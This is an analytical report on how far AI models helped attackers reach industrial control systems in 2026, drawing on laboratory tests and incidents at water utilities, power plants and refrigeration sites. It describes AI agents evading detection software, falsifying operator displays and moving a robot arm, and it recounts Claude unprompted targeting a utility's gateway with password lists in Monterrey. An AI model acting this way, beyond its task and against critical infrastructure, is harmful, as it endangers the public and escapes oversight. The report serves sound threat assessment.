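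Planning tests can also underestimate a model, since an agent that acts can see an error and try something else. Harry Thomas, who co-founded Frenos, told Sabin that the company had used a fairly simple setup and that better supporting software might have improved the results. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) supports his point. In the firm's earlier tests on an office network, Claude Sonnet did about as well as Claude Mythos, a much stronger model, once the testers gave Sonnet software that supplied tools, memory and feedback.

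### A simulated plant

In Cooling Tower, AISI's industrial range, models must carry out a seven-step attack. The version of Mythos Preview that AISI described in April 2026 could not complete it, and The Decoder reported that GPT-5.5 also failed. Both got stuck on ordinary IT steps rather than on the control system, so their failures are weak evidence of how well they could handle industrial equipment.

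The newer version of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected organisations, then became the first model to complete Cooling Tower, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI.

A single completed run shows that the model could handle the industrial steps in this simulation. Its success rate is much less certain, because 3 successes in 10 attempts are compatible with a true rate of about 7 to 65 percent. The size of the improvement over the earlier version is also uncertain. If the earlier version failed all 10 attempts, chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in five. But the newer version was probably better, because it also completed AISI's office-network range, The Last Ones, in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for the earlier version.

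Open-weight models were probably well short of finishing Cooling Tower in mid-2026. AISI found that they lagged about as far behind on its other ranges as on The Last Ones, so a novice who depended on one would have been unlikely to complete the range.

### Real machines in a mock factory

Booz Allen's test is stronger evidence because the equipment was real. Its laboratory in Chantilly, Virginia, has hundreds of office and industrial devices, including controllers, sensors, a motor drive and a robot arm. The firm connected them in layers, as in a working factory, and isolated them from outside networks. *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the models achieved all eight of the firm's objectives. In the last test, they found the robot arm, took administrative control of it and moved it.

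In one run, a model went from breaching the network's outer boundary to acting inside the control zone in just over 16 minutes. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) also counts the time from a "perimeter compromise". The figure therefore leaves out the work of choosing a target and finding a way in, and it is not an average. The intruders at the smaller Polish heating plant were in its network for 11 days, but the plant was unfamiliar to them, its staff might have noticed them, and they wanted to shut down particular machinery.

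Unlike AISI's simulated plant, the laboratory had some defences. Firewalls, barriers between parts of the network and detection software slowed the models or flagged unusual activity, but the models often got around them. Pogorelec doesn't mention any staff responding to the warnings. Someone monitoring a real plant might have disconnected the intruder, if 16 minutes was long enough to notice and act.

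Paul Shaver of the security firm Armadin told Sabin that agents can already study an industrial network without necessarily setting off alarms. The flagged activity in Booz Allen's laboratory shows that they don't always avoid detection. Irregular's exercises in evading detection suggest the same, since GPT-6 Astra succeeded about half the time.

The models also recovered from mistakes. One tried to take over the display that operators use to monitor the plant, but edited the wrong version. After detecting no change, it edited the right version and took over the screen. It then found that a single gateway led to fourteen industrial devices, including every programmable controller it had found, and identified a way to send commands to the controllers while showing the operators false information.

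The unchanged screen showed the model that it had failed, but feedback in a real plant may be less clear. For example, a control screen may show that a pump has stopped, but not whether another pump has taken over or anyone has lost water.

### How much expert help the models needed

Booz Allen's operators gave the models only the boundaries of the networks, with no engineering documents or guidance about industrial systems. One model still identified a protective relay as critical to safety and worked out a possible way to take control of it.

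This weakens the argument that an attacker must already understand industrial equipment. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) treats that knowledge as the main barrier to physical damage. It also reports that Kaspersky, a security company, warns that industrial firms are entering their technical problems into public AI models and that attackers will eventually benefit from the accumulated knowledge. The seriousness of this risk depends on whether developers train later models on those conversations. Booz Allen's models seem to have started with a good deal of information about industrial devices, but they still had to work out how this factory had connected them.

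In the test that Forescout published on 1 September 2026, Claude needed far more help. A researcher from the company's Vedere Labs team worked with Claude Code to adapt a working attack on a similar model to a programmable controller made by WAGO. Claude could use analysis tools and test its code on the real device.

The researcher had to steer Claude away from dead ends and false leads and help it interpret the controller's software. Claude Sonnet 4.6 crashed the controller but failed to run its own code on it. The researcher then switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and pointed it to the part of the software that contained the flaw. The final stage of development took 8 hours and 32 minutes, spread over several days, and cost $535.74 in model fees.

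Daniel dos Santos, who leads research at Vedere Labs, told Cybersecurity Dive that Claude "needed the researcher's help to focus on what to exploit and how". The article links the test to attacks on American water utilities because both involved programmable controllers, but it doesn't report that the attackers targeted this WAGO model.

The two laboratories got such different results partly because they set different tasks. Booz Allen's models mostly used default passwords and commands that the devices normally accept. Claude had to exploit a flaw deep in the controller's software, without the original source code or a way to see what was happening inside the device. The easier kind of attack is more relevant to novices, and Forescout points out that attackers often don't need such a flaw, since they can misuse a controller's ordinary functions.

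Forescout's test also gives little evidence that AI makes skilled attackers more efficient. Forescout accepts that the same researcher could have adapted the attack without AI in less time, at lower cost and without destroying the controller, although this is a judgement, since nobody timed the researcher working alone. AI did seem to save time once the hardest problem was solved, when Claude went from a harmless test program to two working ones in 12 minutes.

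According to Pogorelec's account of the Booz Allen test, a single run combined research, writing attack code and fixing errors, which used to take several specialists days. That comparison seems to rest on past experience of such work. Timing a team of specialists as they attacked the same factory would provide a firmer one.

The models' ages may also explain some of the difference. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and much stronger models have appeared since. Forescout's result is therefore good evidence of how much help that model needed, but weak evidence of how much help a model would need from an expert in December.

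### From a moved arm to a blackout

On the four-outcome scale, Booz Allen's models clearly reached controller access. The arm's movement was a physical effect, but it did not count as local disruption because the laboratory had no production or customers to disrupt. Forescout reached controller access on one device. AISI's successful runs reached the equivalent of controller access or local disruption, but only in a simulation. Frenos's models reached none of the four outcomes because nobody carried out their plans.

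Moving equipment in a laboratory is still much weaker evidence than causing a blackout would be. Success in the laboratory required moving only a single machine. To cut power to a city, an attacker would also have to overcome the grid's spare capacity and its operators' ability to work the equipment by hand.

Attacking many sites at once is also harder. Suppose a blackout required success at 20 sites on the same evening, and AI had a 90 percent chance at each. If the attempts were independent, all 20 would succeed only about 12 percent of the time. An attacker might not need every site, and AI agents could work on many sites in parallel, which a small human team could not. But an alarm at one site could alert operators at the others.

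The gateway in Booz Allen's laboratory shows how quickly an intruder's control can spread within a single plant. It doesn't show how quickly control could spread across a region, where companies own separate networks and equipment. The result therefore makes local disruption at a badly protected site look more achievable, but it adds much less to the case that an intruder could cause a wide or lasting blackout.

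Forescout's researchers had earlier adapted a related attack for a more dangerous scenario, in which an intruder could override the safety system of a movable bridge. This took substantial expertise and effort, and the company originally advised that many organisations should probably not prioritise defending against such attacks. It now thinks progress in AI should make them reconsider. The 2026 test shows that such attacks could become easier, but Claude did not repeat the bridge work. When the researcher asked it to turn its access to the WAGO controller into lasting remote control, one of its attempts permanently disabled the device.

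### Unnamed models and companies with products to sell

Frenos did not disclose which models it tested. A low success rate could mean that a model lacked the ability or refused the task. If refusals were the cause, an attacker who got around the safeguards might have a much higher success rate. Without the models' names, outsiders can't check which explanation is right or repeat the test.

Frenos's tests also don't show how soon a novice might have a downloadable model as good as the three most successful ones. To check whether AISI's estimated delay of 4 to 7 months also applies to planning industrial attacks, researchers would need the release dates of the models Frenos tested.

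Pogorelec calls the models in Booz Allen's robot-arm test only "frontier AI models", so readers can't tell whether the public could use them or what safeguards they had. For its office-network test in August, the firm named all 18 models. One of the models that gained full control of the network was GLM-5.2, which anyone can download. A company may have a good reason to withhold names, since a ranking could help attackers choose a model, but this makes the results harder to use as evidence about novices.

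Alongside its August report, Booz Allen introduced a product that uses decoys to lead an attacker's AI away from important systems, according to ExecutiveBiz. It also called for enforceable deadlines for operators of critical infrastructure to show they were ready for AI-enabled attacks. A test in which AI gets past ordinary defences is good publicity for the product and makes the deadlines seem more urgent.

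Commercial interest is more likely to affect which objectives a company chooses and which results it emphasises, such as a single 16-minute run. It is not a reason to doubt that the arm moved. The test is also limited because the models achieved every objective, so it can't show how much harder an objective would have to be for them to fail.

Frenos and Forescout also sell security, so both could benefit from dramatic results. But Forescout published its failed attempts, its costs and its doubts about whether AI had helped at all. A company that only wanted to frighten customers would probably have left those out, so Forescout's account of how much help Claude needed deserves more confidence. AISI sells no security products, and it named the models that failed Cooling Tower as well as the one that succeeded.

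### What remains untested about novices

Of the four tests, Booz Allen's is the closest to a novice's situation, because the operators supplied no industrial knowledge. They still had to set up the models and give them clear objectives. Booz Allen concluded from its August test that good supporting software lowers the expertise a user needs, so what a novice could do with AI depends heavily on whether they could get and run such software.

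The operators also had to approve every physical action. A beginner could have done this if it only meant approving whatever the models proposed, but if the operators rejected dangerous or pointless actions, their judgement contributed to the success. A record of how many requests they refused, and why, would help to show whether it did.

A direct test would give one group of beginners the same models and objectives, and a second group the same laboratory with only a search engine. The second group is necessary because the factory had devices with default passwords, and some beginners might find those and change a setting without AI. The models would then account for less of the first group's success. If many people in the first group reached a controller and almost nobody in the second did, that would be strong evidence that the models help beginners attack industrial equipment.

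A test that counted only successful attacks would miss some of the danger. Industrial systems can react badly to unexpected traffic and commands, and Sabin notes that even a failed attack could disrupt essential services. Claude accidentally destroyed Forescout's controller while an expert was supervising. A beginner who lost control of an agent in the same way at a working plant might stop a pump without knowing how to operate it.

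## Attacks on utilities and industrial controllers in 2026

In January 2026 someone broke into the water utility that serves Monterrey, Mexico, using AI for most of the technical work. The intruder showed no sign of knowing anything about industrial equipment. This is the best-documented case outside a laboratory of AI guiding such a person towards a utility's controls.

### The water utility in Monterrey

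Gambit Security asked Dragos to study the break-in, which was part of the wider campaign against Mexican public bodies. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* is based on more than 350 files from the break-in, most of them AI-written attack programs. Claude planned the work and wrote and refined the tools, while OpenAI's GPT models processed the stolen data and produced reports in Spanish.

The attacker was already inside a water utility's office network when Claude surveyed it. According to SecurityWeek's *Claude AI Guided Hackers Toward OT Assets During Water Utility Intrusion*, the attacker had not asked Claude to look for industrial systems. Claude found a gateway, a server that passes data between the office network and the industrial systems and lets staff monitor and control equipment. It identified the gateway's purpose, rated it a high-value target and recommended attacking it.

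The gateway's login page required only a password. Claude read the supplier's documentation, drew up lists of likely passwords and tried them in two automated rounds, but none worked. The attacker then went back to stealing data elsewhere. The attacker had got into the office systems, but Dragos found no evidence that anyone had reached the control systems or seen how the plant was running.

The attempt failed because the gateway's password wasn't on Claude's lists. If the owner had kept the default password, as the owners of many devices at the Polish wind and solar farms did in 2025, the attacker might have got into the gateway, although there may have been other barriers behind it.

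Dragos puts most weight on the time that AI saved. The main program Claude wrote had 17,000 lines and 49 modules, all built on publicly known techniques. Dragos estimates that such tools would normally take days or weeks to develop, and Claude produced them in hours. Whether this was efficiency uplift or capability uplift depends on whether the attacker could have written the tools unaided, and Dragos does not know who the attacker was.

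Finding the gateway looks more like capability uplift. Dragos concluded that the attacker had no meaningful knowledge of industrial systems and that Claude supplied that knowledge. Someone who doesn't know what an industrial gateway is could easily overlook one in a list of servers.

But a person can be good at hacking and know nothing about pumps, as is probably true of many penetration testers. Evidence of the attacker's skill from the wider campaign is also mixed. Dragos could not link the attacker to any known group, and the main clue to their identity is their consistent use of Spanish. In this case, therefore, AI helped someone with no evident industrial knowledge, who may or may not have been a novice at hacking.

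### What "more visible" means

Dragos concluded that current AI models "do not provide novel ICS or OT-specific capabilities" (ICS stands for industrial control systems and OT for operational technology). In its view, AI made industrial equipment more visible to attackers who were already inside an office network. Dragos said it had not seen real attackers use AI that could disrupt infrastructure by itself, and it thinks some public discussion has exaggerated that danger.

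AI could make successful attacks much more common by pointing out targets that intruders would otherwise miss, even if it gave them no new capability. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 intruders get into the office networks of different utilities, and that 5 percent of the gateways there have an easily guessed password. If 10 of the intruders notice the gateway and try it, the expected number who get through is 0.5. If AI points it out to 80 of them and they all try it, the expected number is 4, although each attempt is no more likely to succeed.

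Dragos sells monitoring for industrial networks and advises that firewalls and passwords are no longer sufficient without it. It has little reason to play down the threat, so its finding that AI supplied nothing new deserves some trust. However, the finding is becoming dated, because the attacker used the models available between December 2025 and February 2026, before any model had completed AISI's industrial plant simulation or moved Booz Allen's robot arm.

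### The warning about Siemens controllers

On 19 August 2026 five US agencies issued a more alarming assessment. NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026) warned the owners of a common family of industrial controllers that hackers were targeting them with programs written by AI. (CISA is the federal cybersecurity agency, DOE the Department of Energy and EPA the Environmental Protection Agency.)

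The agencies present much of the activity in the warning as fact. Hackers were searching for Siemens controllers in the US that their owners had left open to the internet. They used AI and public information to write attack programs, which they disguised as ordinary monitoring tools. They exploited default or weak passwords, and read and changed data on controllers. This counts as controller access on the four-outcome scale.

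The agencies judged it "likely" that the hackers were studying their targets and preparing to disrupt them later. They were less sure why the hackers had changed data, and suggested reconnaissance, testing or preparation for an attack. They listed equipment damage and safety incidents as possible consequences, but reported no cases of either.

The agencies also wrote that AI was "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required" to develop working attack programs for industrial systems. This is their most important statement for the question about novices, but they offered no measurements to support it. They did not compare the work with and without AI, describe how skilled the hackers were, or explain how they knew that AI had written the programs. They may have classified evidence on all three points. But such a warning is meant to make owners protect their equipment, and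 the agencies don't need to establish whether AI's effect is large or moderate to do that.

Greig (2026) notes in *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools* that the agencies did not attribute the activity to anyone. AI probably made the attackers more efficient if a state team wrote the programs, or let them do something they couldn't have done otherwise if a less skilled group did. The published facts fit both possibilities.

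Brian Proctor, the chief executive of Frenos, told Greig that the barrier to such attacks used to be expertise and is now time. He said reconnaissance is the first half of an operation and the second half takes little effort. That is plausible for a single pump that anyone can reach over the internet, but much less so for a power grid, since the attackers in Ukraine spent months inside power companies' networks and still caused only short outages.

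### Water systems in the United States

The warning came three weeks after hackers disrupted water systems. In late July, malicious activity affected technology at more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota, according to CBS News' *U.S. investigating whether Iran was behind cyberattack on Minnesota water systems* (2026). Greig reports that by early August, dozens of utilities in at least 12 states had reported intrusions.

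The physical effects were small. Water pressure changed in some towns, and officials advised residents to boil their water as a precaution, because low pressure can let contamination into the pipes. Officials had seen no sign that any supply in Minnesota had become unsafe to drink, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' news summary *US Sees Iran Likely Behind Cyberattack on 30+ Minnesota Water Systems* (2026). At other utilities, intruders may have done no more than gain access to a controller.

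Within days, investigators thought Iranian hackers were probably responsible. The US was at war with Iran at the time. Three weeks later, *What we know so far about the hacking campaign against US water systems* (Jones, 2026) still described Iran-linked groups as suspects. US officials have linked the Iranian group CyberAv3ngers to previous attacks on American water utilities in 2023, and earlier in 2026 they identified it as a unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards called Shahid Kaveh, according to Martin (2026), in *France blames Iran for fridge cyberattacks, says some caused fires*.

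Nobody has published evidence that AI helped to disrupt the water systems. The case for a link is circumstantial. *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (Sabin, 2026) describes the Siemens controllers both as the target of the AI-written programs and as having a key role in the water attacks. But different groups could have attacked the same equipment, or one group could have used other tools against the water systems. The five agencies described reconnaissance and preparation, and did not connect the AI-written programs with the changes in water pressure.

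Even if the link were proven, it would probably involve people who already had the skill. Shahid Kaveh, which may have carried out the attacks, had been interfering with water controllers since 2023. AI may have let the group reach more towns in a week, which would support the claim that AI makes skilled hackers more efficient.

### A British power plant

In the same month, a power plant in Britain went offline for four days. *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days* (Zorz, 2026) recounts the original story, which The Telegraph based on unnamed sources. Michael Shanks, a British energy minister, then confirmed that a cyber incident had affected a "small-scale energy generator" but did not name it.

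The attribution is weakly supported. Typical coverage, such as The Irish Times' *Iran-linked hackers accused of cyberattack that shut down British power plant* (2026), reports an accusation against hackers linked to Iran. Markus Mueller of Nozomi Networks told Sabin that he had medium confidence that the same attackers were behind the British and American incidents. He also said that outsiders did not know what type of plant was attacked in Britain or which devices the hackers had reached.

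James Griffiths, a former adviser at GCHQ, told Zorz that nothing had been released about how the attack happened. There is therefore no public evidence of whether AI played a part.

It isn't clear whether the hackers stopped the plant through its controls or the staff shut it down as a precaution after finding an intruder. The difference matters because a novice who knows nothing about industrial equipment can still cause local disruption if the owner doesn't trust its own systems after a break-in. In 2021, Colonial Pipeline shut down the largest fuel pipeline in the US after criminals locked its office computers, although they hadn't touched the pipeline's controls.

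### Freezers in France

The attack with the widest physical effects came on the night of 11 October, when hackers changed the settings of refrigeration controllers at about 700 sites in France, mostly supermarkets, so that the equipment heated food instead of cooling it. Large amounts of food spoiled, and at least 15 sites had fires. A supermarket owner estimated that the cost across the country could reach tens of millions of euros, according to Reuters' *French officials blame Iran for refrigerator hacks, vow retaliation* (2026).

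The US government counts food and agriculture among its critical sectors. One shop's freezer is not critical infrastructure on its own, but losing 700 sites in a night is more serious. The hackers also interfered with equipment at several small hydroelectric plants, with moderate effects.

France attributed the attack to Shahid Kaveh on 9 November. CERT-FR's *Activités cyber offensives menées par des acteurs iraniens liés au CGRI* (2026) sets out the French security agencies' evidence. The servers used in the attack had also been used to survey energy and water equipment, with a method Shahid Kaveh had used since at least April. The attackers used the unit's usual scanning service and left traces of Farsi, and a propaganda outlet linked to the unit publicised the attack on 13 October. The surveying is the most persuasive evidence, because anyone can use a public scanning service or plant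 a few words of Farsi. Prosecutors have requested international arrest warrants. Iran routinely denies such accusations.

CERT-FR does not mention AI, and the unit's history suggests it didn't need much help. By June 2024 it had programs for finding, entering and controlling industrial equipment from three manufacturers. In March and April 2026 it claimed a sabotage campaign whose targets included refrigeration equipment in Israel. Chatbots already existed in 2024, so AI could have helped write even the older programs, but the unit was operating long before AI agents could do most of the work.

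The number of sites is not a sign of AI either, since an ordinary program can repeat one command on identical devices. Each freezer fails separately, so the attackers, unlike those striking a power grid at many points, did not have to choose the right combination of sites or succeed at all of them.

### The second wave

Three weeks later, freezers failed across Europe. Martin (2026), in *Second wave of suspected cyberattacks hits supermarket freezers across Europe*, reported more than 50 affected stores in Belgium, a limited number in Sweden, and over a dozen in Ireland, Estonia, the Netherlands and Luxembourg. The number of affected countries later rose to at least 11. The affected sites included three belonging to France's national blood service, where separate monitoring saved the stored products.

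The French accusation against Iran does not cover this wave of attacks, and there are competing explanations for it. DomainTools Investigations' *European Refrigeration Systems Cyber Sabotage* (2026) reports that two pro-Russian hacktivist groups claimed responsibility for the supermarket attacks in a video on 4 November. But every detail in the video was already public, and no independent forensic evidence supports the claim. Romania's cybersecurity director thought the attacks were technically unsophisticated and did not suspect a state. A spokesperson for Belgium's cybersecurity agency told Martin that it might never be possible to identify the attackers.

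The Belgian agency did not know whether the attackers had used AI. Its spokesperson said AI was partly responsible for a general rise in incidents, but that is only weak evidence that the attackers used it in this one.

Of the attacks in 2026 that had physical effects, this one looks most like something a novice could have done. DomainTools Investigations found that the affected systems were open to the internet with default passwords and settings. It called the method "trivial" and said that anyone who discovered the systems could have interfered with them. The attackers misused functions that technicians use every day, so they did not need to write malware or understand much about refrigeration. Euronews' *Hackers probed Europe’s fridge systems weeks before cyberattacks* (2026) reports that someone had probed the systems weeks in advance, which suggests planning but not necessarily skill.

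The same simplicity makes AI less likely to have been essential. Danfoss, which made some of the controllers, described earlier attacks on its equipment in a 2025 newsletter. Hackers had targeted 40 stores in Israel. They had also targeted Russian supermarkets at the start of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, months before ChatGPT was released.

### The cases side by side

| Case | Attacker's skill | Role of AI | Outcome |
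|---|---|---|---|
| Monterrey water utility, January | Unclear at hacking, no sign of industrial knowledge | Did most of the technical work and found the gateway unprompted | Office entry |
| Siemens controllers in the US, August | Unknown | Helped write attack programs, according to the agencies | Controller access |
| US water systems, July and August | Probably experienced, if the suspicion of Iran is right | None shown | Local disruption in some towns |
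| British power plant, July | Unknown, with Iran-linked hackers suspected | None shown | Local disruption |
| French refrigeration and small hydroelectric plants, October | Experienced state unit, according to France | None shown | Local disruption at hundreds of sites |
| European refrigeration, November | Unknown, and the method needed little | None shown | Local disruption in at least 11 countries |

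The refrigeration attacks are hard to place on the scale because they caused small failures over a very wide area. They were larger than a problem at one plant or in one town, but they were not blackouts. None of the six cases produced a wide or lasting blackout.

Two cases in this small group have evidence of AI use, and neither caused any reported physical disruption. The four that did cause disruption have no published evidence of AI use. This doesn't show that AI makes attacks less effective, because the evidence is uneven. Gambit recovered the Mexican attacker's files, but the public knows almost nothing about how the British plant was disrupted. Investigators can also miss AI that ran on the attacker's own computer.

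### Familiar weaknesses or falling barriers

Dragos stresses that attackers who use AI still rely on old weaknesses, such as poor passwords and open connections from office networks to plant networks. Doc McConnell, a former CISA branch chief now at the security company Finite State, takes a similar view in *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats* (Alspach, 2026). He thinks AI mainly increases the volume and pace of "run-of-the-mill attacks", and that much of what the industry has seen required nothing novel.

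The five agencies stress that attackers need less expertise than before. Samuel Linares, who leads industrial security at the consulting firm Accenture, told Alspach that even someone who knows nothing about industrial systems can use the new models as a guide to doing "very dangerous things" in them. Harry Thomas of Frenos said AI can now supply knowledge that an attacker might once have needed to get from an engineer.

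Victor Wieczorek of GuidePoint Security also argued that AI could make rare equipment worth studying. Hackers used to have little reason to study a system if perhaps only a dozen examples existed, but if a model can study it in three minutes for $3, the work is worthwhile even for a single target. His figures are too low for a hard case like the controller in Forescout's test, which took days, but they may be about right for equipment whose weakness is a default password in a public manual.

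Dragos and the agencies disagree partly because they define a new capability differently. Dragos means a technique that nobody had before, and it found that AI did not give the attackers one in Monterrey. The agencies mean a technique that a person could not have used without AI, and this is what capability uplift refers to. Dragos's finding therefore does not refute the claim that barriers are falling. Dragos itself writes that attackers will need less skill and industrial knowledge as the tools improve.

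Sources still disagree about how far this has gone. Dragos studied one intrusion closely and saw AI find an entry point to the industrial network but fail to get in. Six months later, the agencies described AI-written programs that could read and change data on controllers. Better models may explain some of the difference, and so may easier targets, because attackers can reach a controller exposed to the internet without going through an office network.

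Dragos published better evidence than the agencies, because it examined the attacker's files and described what the model did at each step. The agencies can probably see many more attacks, but they have asked the public to take their central statement on trust. Their warning is good evidence that attackers are using AI against industrial controllers, but much weaker evidence that those attackers include unskilled people. Linares's statement about people with no industrial knowledge is a reasonable prediction from laboratory tests, but the Monterrey attack, which Alspach gives as a real-world example, failed at the login page.

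### Whether a novice disrupted infrastructure because of AI

None of the six cases shows AI enabling an unskilled person to disrupt infrastructure. In Monterrey, AI supplied knowledge the attacker lacked, but there was no disruption and the attacker may have been a capable hacker. The Siemens case involved AI, but there is no known disruption or attacker. The suspects in the American, British and French attacks are Iranian, and at least the unit France named had years of experience.

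The November attacks are the ones a novice could most plausibly have carried out. If the police identified an unskilled teenager as the culprit, that would prove that a novice can spoil food in several countries at once and interfere with a blood bank. It would not establish what AI contributed, even if the teenager's computer contained many chatbot conversations, because anyone who found the controllers and tried the default password could have done the same.

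What was said in the conversations would matter more than the fact that they took place. A person who had tried for weeks to get into a controller, asked a model what was going wrong and got in that evening would come close to a counterexample to the claim that AI has not enabled novices. So would someone who simply told an agent to cause trouble at a nearby utility and left it to find the equipment, as Claude did in Monterrey.
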